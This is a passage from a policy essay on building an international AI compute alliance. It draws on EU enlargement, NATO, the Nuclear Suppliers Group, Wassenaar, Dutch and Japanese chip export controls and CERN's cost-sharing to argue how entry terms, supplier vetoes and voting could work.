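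| Chip security | Each chip's identity, owner, site and operator; transfers within seven days | Location pings; 300 randomly chosen servers | Daily pings; two surprise visits a year | No new chips until the operator accounts for those missing |
| Weight security | A plan for each site that holds frontier weights | Logs, staff vetting and an attempted break-in | Yearly and after major changes | No new weights until the site passes |
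| Model testing | Notice before training; a safety case and test results | Independent tests of the model | Before wide internal use, before release and every six months | The member blocks or withdraws the model |
| Incidents | First report within 72 hours; full report within 30 days | Developers' logs and staff interviews | After each serious incident; a yearly drill | Public warning if late; suspension for concealment |
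| Repression | Relevant laws and government purchases of AI | Contracts, court records and testimony | Every two years | Independent review; no supplies to the offending agency |

The applicant would submit all its filings before joining and receive its first chips after passing a full inspection. If suppliers also committed to deliver within a fixed period after the inspection, they could not delay delivery by adding new conditions.

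With eight chips to a server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. If 1 percent of the servers are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing server. If a pair of inspectors needs ten minutes per server, four pairs could check the sample in two working days.

The same visit would usually miss smaller thefts. If 12 servers were missing, holding about 100 chips, it would have a 25 percent chance of detecting the loss, and inspectors would have to check about 2,800 servers to raise that chance to 95 percent. If two servers were missing, the visit would detect the loss about 5 percent of the time. Two servers hold 16 chips, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites.

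Daily pings would cover every chip but produce false alarms. If one chip in a thousand failed to answer on an ordinary day, an applicant with 100,000 chips would have 100 failures to explain. Inspectors could ignore a chip until it had missed three days in a row, which would eliminate almost all false alarms from random faults but not those from a network failure at a whole site. Neither pings nor samples would reveal chips that the applicant had never declared. To find those, inspectors would have to look for buildings that use more electricity than their registered chips need, and listen to the people who work there.

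## Do promises made to gain entry last after entry?

A country has the strongest reason to meet an alliance's conditions before it joins. Afterward, it already has much of the reward and may also have a vote on its own punishment. The European Union and NATO both admitted former communist states on demanding terms, so their records show which kinds of promise last. New EU members mostly kept the economic rules, but Hungary and Poland later broke democratic ones. The EU's main procedure for such cases never led to a penalty, and NATO's treaty has no procedure for suspending a member.

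### How a state joins the EU

EU leaders set the entry conditions at a summit in Copenhagen in June 1993. According to the Council of the EU's *How EU enlargement works*, a candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law and minority rights. It also needs a market economy that can withstand competition, and the capacity to apply the whole body of EU law (the acquis). The members also consider whether they are ready for another member.

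An application to join the EU goes to the Council, where the member governments meet. They decide unanimously whether to make the applicant a candidate. They must all agree again to open negotiations and again to close them, as the European Commission's *EU accession process* (2020) sets out. The European Parliament must then consent, and every member must ratify the accession treaty.

The candidate has little power to change the rules, so the talks are mostly about how and when it will adopt them. Negotiators divide the body of EU law, called the acquis, into 35 chapters on subjects such as energy and public procurement. EU4Moldova's *Handbook on the negotiations for the accession of the Republic of Moldova* (2024) distinguishes the opening, interim and closing benchmarks that a candidate must meet at each stage. Under current practice, the chapters on courts, corruption and fundamental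 rights open first and close last, and the Commission can hold up other chapters if reform in these areas stalls.

An accession treaty can also delay some of the benefits and duties of membership. When eight former communist states joined the EU in 2004, existing members could restrict the entry of workers from those states for up to seven years. Poland could limit foreigners' purchases of its farmland for twelve years.

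### When the prospect of entry changed policy

The political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier led a project that compared how candidate countries in central and eastern Europe adopted EU rules in many policy areas. In *Governance by conditionality* (2004), they concluded that adoption depended mainly on how credible the EU's conditions were and how much the government stood to lose at home from the reforms.

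Credibility has two parts, because a candidate must believe both that it will get in if it reforms and that it will stay out if it doesn't. A simple inequality captures this. A government will reform if

(p − q) × R > C

where R is what membership is worth to the government, C is the cost of reform, p is the chance of entry with reform and q is the chance without it. Suppose R is 100 and C is 40. If p is 90 percent and q is 10 percent, reform is worth 80 to the government, and it goes ahead. If the EU's own doubts lower p to 40 percent, reform is worth only 30, and the government refuses. It also refuses if the EU is so eager to expand that q rises to 60 percent.

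The political risk of meeting entry conditions can depend on who governs, as it did in Slovakia. In 1997 the EU declined to open membership negotiations with Slovakia because Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's government had weakened democratic institutions. Mečiar would have risked losing power by meeting the EU's conditions, and he did not meet them. Voters replaced his government in 1998, negotiations began in 2000, and Slovakia joined with its neighbours in 2004. Milada Anna Vachudova's *Europe Undivided* (2005) argues that the EU influenced such countries largely by strengthening the opposition, which could offer voters a route to membership that the government had closed.

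Later candidates had more reason to doubt the EU's promise of membership. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2017) contrasts Croatia, which joined eight years after opening negotiations, with Turkey and Macedonia. Between 55 and 59 percent of EU citizens opposed Turkish membership from 2005 to 2010, whether or not Turkey met the conditions. Vetoes, mostly from Cyprus and France, froze about half of Turkey's negotiating chapters. Greece blocked the start of Macedonia's negotiations over the country's name. Both candidates improved their democratic institutions at first, then slid back as entry began to look unlikely. Domestic politics could explain some of this, especially in Turkey, but the timing fits the theory that candidates reform less when they doubt they will be admitted.

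A compute alliance could weaken the incentive to reform by making its rewards either too doubtful or too certain. If a supplier kept postponing deliveries, applicants would stop reforming. If close American allies expected admission whatever they did, they would have little reason to change anything.

### Which reforms lasted

In *Why No Backsliding?*, Levitz and Pop-Eleches used national statistics, interviews and opinion polls to compare new EU members' conduct before and after accession. They found at most a slowdown in political reform. This early evidence went against Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, who had expected compliance to weaken after entry because the EU could no longer threaten to keep a country out.

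Compliance with single-market law held up especially well. The usual measure is the number of reasoned opinions, the formal warnings the Commission sends before taking a government to court. From 2008 to 2015, most new members received fewer than most old ones, with Poland the main exception. The studies of practical application that Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier review did not find more problems in the new members than in the old, although critics had suspected the newcomers of copying EU rules into national law without applying them. New members that had built specialised offices to handle EU law before they joined did better afterwards.

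The EU can also enforce these market rules without a vote by the members. The Commission can sue a government in the Court of Justice, which can fine it even if it has allies among the other members. In June 2024 the court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay, for failing to carry out an earlier ruling on asylum.

Democratic rules proved much weaker. Governments in Hungary from 2010 and in Poland from 2015 concentrated power and undermined independent institutions. Complying with the rules would have threatened their hold on office, as it had threatened Mečiar's. Romania's government backed down in a similar dispute, but it gave up little by complying. It had broken the rules only to remove an unpopular president who was unlikely to win another election.

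Even a court victory could come too late. Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges, which forced many out, and later yielded to an EU legal challenge. It compensated judges instead of reinstating them, so the government kept much of what it had gained.

### The limits of Article 7

The EU's special remedy for such cases is Article 7 of its treaty, under which a member can lose its voting rights. All the other members must first agree that the accused has committed a serious and persistent breach. The Commission triggered the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament did so against Hungary in 2018. While both governments were in office, each promised to protect the other from sanctions. Neither case reached the penalty stage, according to *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (Genovese, 2026).

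The earlier stages also achieved little. The Council held repeated hearings on Hungary and could have sent it formal recommendations. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026) points out that the Council had sent none after almost eight years. The case against Poland closed in 2024, after an election changed the government. The case against Hungary was still open in the autumn of 2026, although voters there had changed the government too.

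The Court of Justice has since opened another route by ruling that Hungary had breached the EU's founding values themselves, as well as particular laws. This was the first such finding against any member, according to SIEPS's *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026). The court reserved such findings for serious and systemic violations. The case concerned a law restricting minors' access to portrayals of homosexuality and gender transition, which Hungary's new government had not repealed as of September.

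### What withholding money achieved in Hungary

From 2022 the EU backed its demands by freezing about €36 billion earmarked for Hungary, according to the legal scholars John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele in Verfassungsblog's *Unfreezing EU Funds Without Melting the Rule of Law* (2026). It used three legal instruments. One protects the EU budget from corruption, another governs the post-pandemic recovery fund, and the third requires governments to respect fundamental rights when they spend regional aid.

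The budget rule was the important innovation because members can apply it by qualified majority, normally 55 percent of the states representing 65 percent of the EU's population, so Hungary alone could not block it. In December 2022 the Council used it to suspend about €6.3 billion, or 55 percent of the commitments in three regional programmes.

Hungary could still trade its vetoes in other areas. In December 2023 the Commission accepted a Hungarian judicial reform and released €10.2 billion of the money frozen under the other instruments. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reported that this happened on the eve of a summit at which Hungary had threatened to link decisions on Ukraine to its EU funds. Morijn and Scheppele regard the reform as inadequate and the release as a way to buy Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's consent. The European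 Parliament sued the Commission over the release, and in February 2026 an adviser to the court sided with the Parliament.

At the end of 2024, Hungary permanently lost €1.04 billion in EU funds because it had not met the conditions by the deadline, the first such loss for any member, according to Fortune (2025). Another €19 billion was still frozen at the time. Even so, Orbán made only partial reforms and remained in office until an election in April 2026.

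Péter Magyar won that election after campaigning to recover the funds. In May the new government and the Commission agreed on terms for releasing €16.4 billion, including €10 billion from the recovery fund, Euronews (2026) reported. By October the government had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, by its own count, and the Council had lifted the 2022 measures. Lifting them released €4.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). That is €2.1 billion less than the original suspension, a difference of about twice the annual loss in 2024.

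On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for the €10 billion. Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) says officials expected only a minimal deduction for the unmet condition.

Withholding money therefore did not reform Orbán's government. It gave his challenger a popular promise to campaign on and, after the election, a reason to carry it out quickly, much as exclusion had done in Slovakia. Morijn and Scheppele believe that frozen funds influenced the elections in both Hungary and Poland, but nobody can say how many votes they changed. More than three years passed between the suspension and Orbán's defeat.

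The EU may also have released money too soon. In February 2024 it unfroze €137 billion for Poland after a pro-European coalition took office with a plan to repair the courts. Poland's president then blocked the necessary laws. Morijn and Scheppele argue that the EU had given up its leverage for a promise the government could not keep. They wanted the Commission to make Hungary show that its new laws worked in practice. The 31 August 2026 deadline for the recovery money left little time for that.

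### Joining NATO

NATO's founding treaty lets its members invite another European state to join by unanimous agreement. In its *Study on NATO Enlargement* (1995), the alliance said it expected candidates to have a working democracy and market economy, treat minorities fairly, settle disputes with their neighbours peacefully, keep their armed forces under civilian control and be able to contribute to common defence. It deliberately set no fixed checklist.

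In 1999 NATO added the Membership Action Plan, in which candidates submit a yearly programme of political, military, financial, security and legal preparations, and NATO comments on it. Completing the plan does not guarantee an invitation. Macedonia had been in the plan for nine years when Greece blocked its invitation in 2008 over a dispute about its name. It joined NATO in 2020, after becoming North Macedonia.

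Finland and Sweden needed no such preparation because both were established democracies with capable armed forces. They applied together in May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By that autumn, 28 of the 30 members had ratified their entry, leaving only Turkey and Hungary. Turkey wanted stronger action against Kurdish militants and an end to restrictions on arms sales. Finland joined in April 2023, but Sweden did not join until March 2024, almost 22 months after applying.

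Because Sweden's entry required unanimous approval, the two holdouts could also trade their votes for things that had no bearing on Sweden's fitness to join. Within days of Turkey's ratification, the United States approved a $23 billion sale of F-16 fighters and equipment to Turkey. Hungary's parliament voted to approve Sweden's membership three days after Sweden agreed to sell Hungary four more fighter jets.

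NATO also has trouble enforcing promises after entry. Before they joined in 2004, Latvia and Lithuania committed to spending 2 percent of GDP on defence. By 2014 each was spending less than 1 percent. NATO could criticise them, but it could not freeze funds as the EU can. The threat from Russia, which seized Crimea that year, led both to raise their spending sharply, and NATO's 2025 estimates put Lithuania at 4 percent and Latvia at 3.7.

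### Who pays for a shared benefit?

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained why allies might spend unevenly on defence. They treated deterrence as a public good. If American forces deter an attack on the alliance, they protect Belgium without protecting Italy any less. Each ally takes into account the defence that others have bought, and buys more only while another unit is worth more to it than the unit costs.

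Suppose a unit of defence costs 30. A large ally values each further unit at 60 minus the number the alliance already has, and a small ally values it at 40 minus that number. Alone, the large ally would buy 30 units and the small one 10. In an alliance, the large ally still buys 30. Another unit would then be worth only 10 to the small ally, so it buys nothing and the large ally pays for everything. The best total for the pair is 35 units, because one more would then be worth 25 to the large ally and 5 to the small one, which together equal its cost. The alliance therefore has five units too few.

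Olson and Zeckhauser tested this with NATO's figures for 1964 and found that richer allies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. The United States spent about 9 percent and Luxembourg less than 2. Portugal spent heavily despite its small economy, but it was fighting for its own ends, to keep its African colonies.

The pattern weakened later. *Burden Sharing, Strategy, and the Design of NATO* (1980), by Todd Sandler and John Forbes, argued that this happened because NATO had come to rely more on conventional forces. A tank division in Germany cannot defend Norway at the same time, so each ally has more reason to pay for its own protection. *Free-riding in Alliances* (2015), by Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer, instead examined how the other allies responded to changes in American and Soviet spending. It found widespread free-riding, but no tendency for smaller allies to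 do more of it.

Recent military spending by NATO members depends heavily on their distance from Russia. NATO's 2025 estimates put Poland's spending at about 4.5 percent of GDP, compared with 3.2 percent for the United States. The United States still accounted for roughly three-fifths of allied military spending and a little over half of allied GDP. Its share of spending overstates its contribution to Europe's defence, because the same budget pays for forces in the Pacific.

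NATO's spending pledges have had mixed results. In 2014 the allies agreed to move towards spending 2 percent of GDP on defence within a decade, when only the United States, Britain and Greece were spending that much. By 2025 NATO expected every member with armed forces to reach the target, after a Russian invasion and repeated American threats to withdraw protection. In June 2025 the allies set a new target of 5 percent by 2035, with at least 3.5 percent for core defence and up to 1.5 percent for related needs such as infrastructure and cybersecurity. Spain immediately said it could meet its military obligations with 2.1 percent. The agreement calls for annual plans and a review in 2029 but sets no penalty for missing the target.

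For a compute alliance, the theory predicts that members will readily pay for chips they can use themselves but be reluctant to fund safety research and model testing, which protect everyone. The United States would probably pay for most of that work, as it once did for deterrence. To get other members to contribute, the alliance should make each year's chips or computing time conditional on payment. With only a spending pledge, members could fall short after joining, as Latvia did.

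### Entry terms that would last

Poland's case suggests that an alliance should release benefits in return for reforms already in force. Suppose it promises a new member 100,000 chips. If it delivers them all in the first year, it can later withhold only replacements. If it delivers 20,000 a year, a member that breaks the rules after the second delivery stands to lose the other 60,000. Deliveries should not end after five years, because the alliance would then lose this leverage. It could add another year's delivery after each successful inspection.

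The alliance should also be able to impose small penalties. Governments hesitate to suspend all of another member's votes because the step is so drastic, whereas the Commission could deduct a little from Hungary's recovery money for one missed condition. An alliance could likewise cut a delivery by 5 percent for late incident reports and stop it altogether for hidden chips. It should publish the scale of penalties in advance, because members that doubt they will be rewarded for complying may behave as Turkey and Macedonia did.

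Suspending a member should not require a unanimous vote. Suppose each member other than the accused has a 5 percent chance of voting to protect it, independently of the rest. In an alliance of 12, the other eleven would all vote for a penalty 57 percent of the time, and in an alliance of 27, unanimity would drop to 26 percent. The real odds could be worse, since a government that expects to be accused next has a strong reason to vote no. Under a two-thirds rule, the vote in this example would almost always succeed, even with 27 members.

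The alliance could go further and make suspension automatic. If inspectors reported a serious breach, the next delivery would stop after 30 days unless two-thirds of the other members voted to let it go ahead, so a single ally could not protect the accused member. The accused member should also have a quick appeal to an independent panel, because a majority might otherwise punish it for an unrelated quarrel.

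Admission calls for similar limits. The founders could let a large majority approve an applicant, set a deadline for objections, and require any objector to name the published condition that the applicant has failed. While Finland and Sweden waited to join NATO, Britain and other allies promised to help them if they were attacked. Willing members of a compute alliance could similarly lend a qualified applicant computing time during a dispute. A state whose export licence the applicant needs would still have a practical veto.

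The comparison with Europe is weakest on the size and speed of the rewards. The EU accounted for almost 75 percent of the western Balkan countries' trade when Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier reviewed those countries' progress, and no compute alliance could offer a benefit that large. The EU also has a court whose rulings national judges apply, and it can deduct unpaid fines from the money it owes a member. But an interruption in chip deliveries might hurt a member sooner than a delayed road grant would, because AI hardware becomes outdated so quickly.

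A breach could do damage before the alliance responded. The EU took years to respond to Hungary, while a thief can copy model weights in hours. A member that left could also keep running the chips it had already received, unless it had accepted remote controls when it joined.

It would be safer for members to own enough chips for hospitals and other essential services and to rent the capacity for training frontier models. The alliance could then suspend the rented capacity within a day without shutting down a hospital. A government that wanted to train frontier models at home would have to wait longer and pass more inspections before it received enough chips.

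## Can suppliers agree on who may buy?

Withholding chips from a state that breaks the rules works only if no other supplier fills the order. Governments that export nuclear technology have faced this problem since 1974, when India tested a nuclear explosive using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. They responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which has lasted half a century without a treaty or penalties. Its members eventually agreed on a clear test of who may buy, but they have struggled to apply it to large countries and their friends.

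### How France got a veto

Henry Kissinger, then the US secretary of state, chose to begin with a small, discreet meeting of the main exporters. France mattered most because it had refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and so could undercut the others by selling equipment without inspections. Japan and West Germany were also unlikely to join without France. But French diplomats feared that France would appear to belong to a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or that the others would outvote it. Kissinger won France over by promising that the group would decide by consensus, according to records in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

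That promise weakened the first rules. Canada wanted full-scope safeguards, which would require a buyer to open all its nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), including plants it had built itself. France objected, so the 1975 guidelines required inspections only for goods on an agreed list. The members could not settle the question and stopped meeting in 1978. They resumed in 1991, after the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme, and adopted full-scope safeguards in 1992, 18 years after the Indian test.

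### What the members do

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 48 member governments keep two lists, according to the group's own account. The Trigger List covers goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Exporting these goods triggers a requirement for IAEA inspections. The Dual-Use List covers industrial equipment that could also help make a bomb. The members added it in 1992 because Iraq had bought unlisted equipment and used it to build listed items. Since 2004, the group has also expected members to require a licence for any unlisted item that a buyer may intend for a nuclear explosive.

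Each government still makes its own licensing decisions under its own law. When a member refuses to export a dual-use item, it notifies the others, and they consult it before approving a similar sale. This makes it harder for a rejected buyer to try one seller after another. Governments that supply chips could easily copy this practice. If the United States refused to license chip exports to a data centre in Malaysia, the other supplier governments would learn of it before the same customer approached them.

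### Separating votes from purchases

A state can buy nuclear equipment without joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), and membership does not entitle it to any. The same conditions apply to members and outsiders, and most members are large importers. Governments can also adopt the group's guidelines by writing to the IAEA, without applying for membership.

| Country | Helps set the rules | Meets the test for buyers |
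|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes, since 1995 | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes; it bought four South Korean reactors |
| India | No | No, but it has an exemption |
| Pakistan | No | No, but China sells it reactors |

The main proposals for a compute alliance mostly combine the roles of customer and rule-maker by offering chips or models as a benefit of membership. Separating the roles would let the alliance serve many customers while keeping its rule-making body small. Kenya could qualify for chips by passing inspections, and the founders would not have to consider how it might vote. The Netherlands could help write the export rules even if it bought few chips.

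Buyers without a vote would have little protection if the suppliers changed the terms. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, which had won an exemption from the group's export rules only three years earlier, saw this as going back on part of the deal. A chip buyer in the same position would want a guarantee that its existing orders would be filled, and some notice before the rules changed.

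### India's exemption

India has never signed the NPT, and it keeps its weapons facilities closed to inspectors, so it did not meet the 1992 requirement. In 2005 it began negotiating an exemption with the United States. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA inspection, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and follow the NSG's export rules. In September 2008 the NSG agreed by consensus to let its members supply India's inspected facilities.

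Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had resisted the exemption, and any one of them could have blocked it. They gave way after intense American lobbying and a new Indian statement on nuclear testing. France and Russia, which hoped to sell India reactors, supported the exemption. A veto was of limited use to small states that did not want a long quarrel with Washington.

Supporters argued that the deal brought more reactors under inspection and rewarded a country that had not spread its nuclear technology. Critics answered that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. They also thought the deal was unfair to countries that had given up nuclear weapons and received no better access to trade than India. The National Security Archive says the exemption "haunts the nonproliferation regime". Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it.

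Consensus also makes an exemption hard to withdraw. The 2008 decision does not end automatically if India tests another weapon, and repealing it would require the consent of governments whose companies sell to India. An alliance that had to exempt an important partner could give the exemption an end date. The partner would then need the members' agreement to renew it, and one friendly member could not keep it in place by blocking repeal.

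### India's blocked membership

India applied to join the NSG in 2016. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a procedure that members adopted in 1993 requires a new state to accept the guidelines in full and be invited by consensus. China insisted that the members first agree on a common rule for countries outside the NPT, which would also have covered Pakistan's application. Several other members had doubts, but China was the most prominent opponent and the hardest to pressure. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms* reported that India was still seeking entry in June 2026, when Slovakia repeated its support.

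The deadlock has hurt India less than it might have, because India can already buy reactors and fuel. But it has no say over future rules, including any like those of 2011. In a compute alliance that supplied chips only to members, the same veto would have kept India from buying them. Separating the right to buy from membership therefore limits the damage that one hostile member can do.

### China's reactors in Pakistan

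When China joined the NSG in 2004, it had already built one reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and agreed to supply a second. Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards, but the other members let China complete the work it had already promised, which they understood to mean only the second reactor. China later agreed to supply a third and a fourth, saying they fell under its earlier agreement with Pakistan. It then built two much larger reactors at Karachi, and in 2023 it agreed to supply a fifth at Chashma.

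The United States and others objected to China's reactor sales to Pakistan, but the NSG could not stop them. It has no penalties, and any collective decision against China would have needed China's consent. IAEA inspectors visit the reactors China supplied, but Pakistan learned from the sales that it could import reactors without opening the rest of its nuclear programme to inspection.

Russia had already set a precedent in 2001 by shipping fuel to India's Tarapur reactors, although most other members had said that this would violate Russia's commitments.

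The NSG needed China as a member because a large exporter outside the rules could have sold to anyone, but the terms of entry were weak. A chip-making state that joins a compute alliance should have to publish its existing contracts with outsiders, including quantities and final delivery dates. It could then not expand a promise to supply 20,000 chips by 2028 into a promise to supply every data centre the customer later built.

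### Giving up missiles to join

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States, Canada, Japan and four European countries formed in 1987, restricts exports of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its strictest controls cover systems able to carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. From 1993 the United States generally supported new members only if they gave up offensive missiles with that range and payload. This policy exempted the five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

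South Africa accepted this bargain. With Israeli help, it had developed a large rocket that could have launched satellites or carried warheads, and the United States had imposed sanctions on its state arms company in 1991. South Africa cancelled the rocket in 1993, agreed with Washington to dismantle the programme, and joined the regime in 1995. Membership gave South Africa no right to buy missile technology, but helped it regain trust as it emerged from isolation. The government also had its own reasons to stop, since the rocket was expensive and the country had already given up the nuclear weapons it might have carried.

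The concession was more durable than a promise of good conduct, because a country cannot quickly rebuild a missile programme after dispersing its engineers. A compute alliance could ask applicants for a similar concession before admitting them. For example, an applicant whose data centres rented frontier-scale capacity to an embargoed company could end the contract and let inspectors confirm that the chips were being used for other work.

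India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016 and kept missiles with ranges of several thousand kilometres. By then the United States wanted India as a partner, and India had no intention of disarming. The terms of entry depended on the applicant's bargaining power as well as on the rule.

### Russia inside the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use technology. It replaced CoCom, the West's Cold War embargo committee. Its founders wanted to bring Russia into the global market for high technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. All 42 members, including Russia, must agree to any change.

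Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked several major additions to the control lists, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. The other members cannot expel Russia unless it votes for its own removal, as WorldECR (2024) noted. Russia can also keep out new members. Montenegro's government says it has met all the entry conditions but Russia is obstructing it, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

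The other governments have responded by adopting the blocked controls in their own laws. SIPRI reports that Wassenaar's discussions of quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing led to national and EU controls even though the Arrangement could not adopt them. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department introduced a framework for such parallel controls, which CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* calls an early step towards a new regime. The US rule waives licence requirements for exporting many of these goods to countries that adopt equivalent controls. This gives governments a practical reason to adopt them, and no other country can veto the waiver.

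Under this workaround, governments adopt the controls at different times, so a buyer can place orders in the country that acts last. Many countries outside Wassenaar copy its lists, but they may not follow a collection of national rules. Members still find the Arrangement useful and updated its lists again at their December 2025 meeting, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). A compute alliance could avoid much of this trouble by stating from the start that willing members may adopt stricter controls together.

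### Fewer suppliers, stronger vetoes

Far fewer companies control the AI chip supply chain than make nuclear equipment. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use items, compared with one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips. Belfield concludes that only a few states would need to participate actively in an agreement on chips: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

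Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal companies score 2,500. The most advanced lithography scores 10,000, advanced chip packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Cloud computing scores 1,410, about what seven equal companies would score.

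A small group of manufacturers is easier to police than a large one. Suppose each manufacturer of an item has a 5 percent chance of selling to a forbidden buyer, independently of the others. The buyer then has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one seller among 59 manufacturers, a 26 percent chance among six, and a 14 percent chance among three. The real risks are not independent, since manufacturers in one country share a licensing office, but a smaller group still has the advantage.

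Chipmaking requires every step in the supply chain, so the suppliers at any one step can stop an outsider from making advanced chips by refusing to sell to it. Suppliers at every step must cooperate, however, to keep chips flowing to members. Having few suppliers at a step therefore makes it easier to deny chips to outsiders, but it also gives each supplier more power to disrupt deliveries to its partners.

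Some of that power lies outside any democratic alliance. China produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, and the gallium market scores close to 9,800 on the same index. Akimitsu points out that a higher price for such an input would barely affect the cost of the final product, so the danger is losing the supply altogether. According to SIPRI, China has used its export controls on critical minerals against the United States, and against Japan over statements about Taiwan.

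### The Dutch and Japanese test

Denying a buyer a product can be easy when only one company makes it. ASML is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced kind, and it has never shipped one to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed it.

Older deep-ultraviolet machines were harder to control. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon both make advanced versions, and other Japanese companies make equipment that chip factories use alongside these machines. In October 2022 the United States restricted American toolmakers' sales to China. The toolmakers complained that foreign competitors could still sell there, and Washington asked the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar restrictions. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but published no text. Japan's licensing rules took effect that July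 and the Dutch rules in September.

That was much faster than the NSG's 18 years, and involving only three governments must have helped. But Chinese factories used the delay to buy ahead of the rules, so even a small group of suppliers needs to start its controls on the same day. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, partly because of these early purchases and partly because other customers had postponed orders.

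The Netherlands has tightened its rules several times since, but is now resisting further demands. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The bill would cover more deep-ultraviolet machines, including some that Chinese factories already own and need ASML to maintain.

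China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. In late November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do." He said that if the US bill passed, the Netherlands would ask the American administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The Dutch foreign minister repeated the objection during a visit to Beijing, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in publicising the dispute.

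The Dutch veto is weaker than ASML's monopoly suggests, because American export rules already cover some Dutch-made machines. The United States also controls chokepoints at several steps in the supply chain and can use one to overcome resistance at another. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold machines from TSMC or Intel in return, but withholding them would hurt ASML's best customers and the Netherlands' own allies.

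Paying a reluctant supplier might work better than threatening it. Suppose a stricter control would cost the Netherlands 5 in lost profits, while each of five supplier states, including the Netherlands, values the added security at 2. The group would gain 5 overall, but the Netherlands would lose 3, so it would refuse. The other four would gain 8 in total, so they could pay the Netherlands anything between 3 and 8, in money, research funding or guaranteed orders, and all five would be better off. The MATCH Act offers no such payment. The Commerce Department sharply reduced staff contacts with foreign governments in 2025, and SIPRI reports that some American observers expect the Act's approach to fail unless Washington returns to negotiating with its allies.

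Even if these governments settled their dispute, they would have agreed only on what China may not buy. They have no shared test for Brazil, India or Singapore, whose access to AI chips depends on American rules alone. Such a test could be modelled on the NSG's full-scope safeguards. A country would declare all its large data centres, including those that used no imported chips, and open them to inspection. All the suppliers would then allow sales to countries that passed and refuse those that failed.

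## How could cost, computing time and votes be divided?

States that build a data centre together need rules for dividing the costs, the computing time and the votes. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, has divided costs and votes among its members since 1954. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, also divides computing time. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a much more ambitious project to build advanced AI, in which the United States would hold just over half the votes.

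### What CERN's members pay and receive

CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income. In 2026 the 25 members owe a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs, according to CERN. Germany pays 20.4 percent, the United Kingdom 15.1 percent and France 13 percent. Estonia pays 0.17 percent, or about 2 million francs.

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), members can cap any state's share of the costs and lower the dues of poorer states. A state that joins late also pays towards equipment the others have already bought, which reduces their bills. This payment is an example of the entry fee in club theory. A compute alliance would have to base such a fee on the hardware's current value, because AI chips lose value much faster than an accelerator tunnel.

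Each member state has one vote in CERN's governing Council, and a budget needs approval from two-thirds of the states voting. Under that rule alone, the 17 smallest contributors, which together pay 23 percent of the total, could adopt a budget opposed by the eight states that pay the other 77 percent.

In CERN's Finance Committee, which advises the Council, a budget recommendation needs the support of two-thirds of the states voting. Under the committee's terms of reference, published by CERN (2022), those supporters must also pay at least 70 percent of the contributions of the states present and 51 percent of all contributions. CERN explains in a draft resolution that financial decisions should have enough support from the states that fund them.

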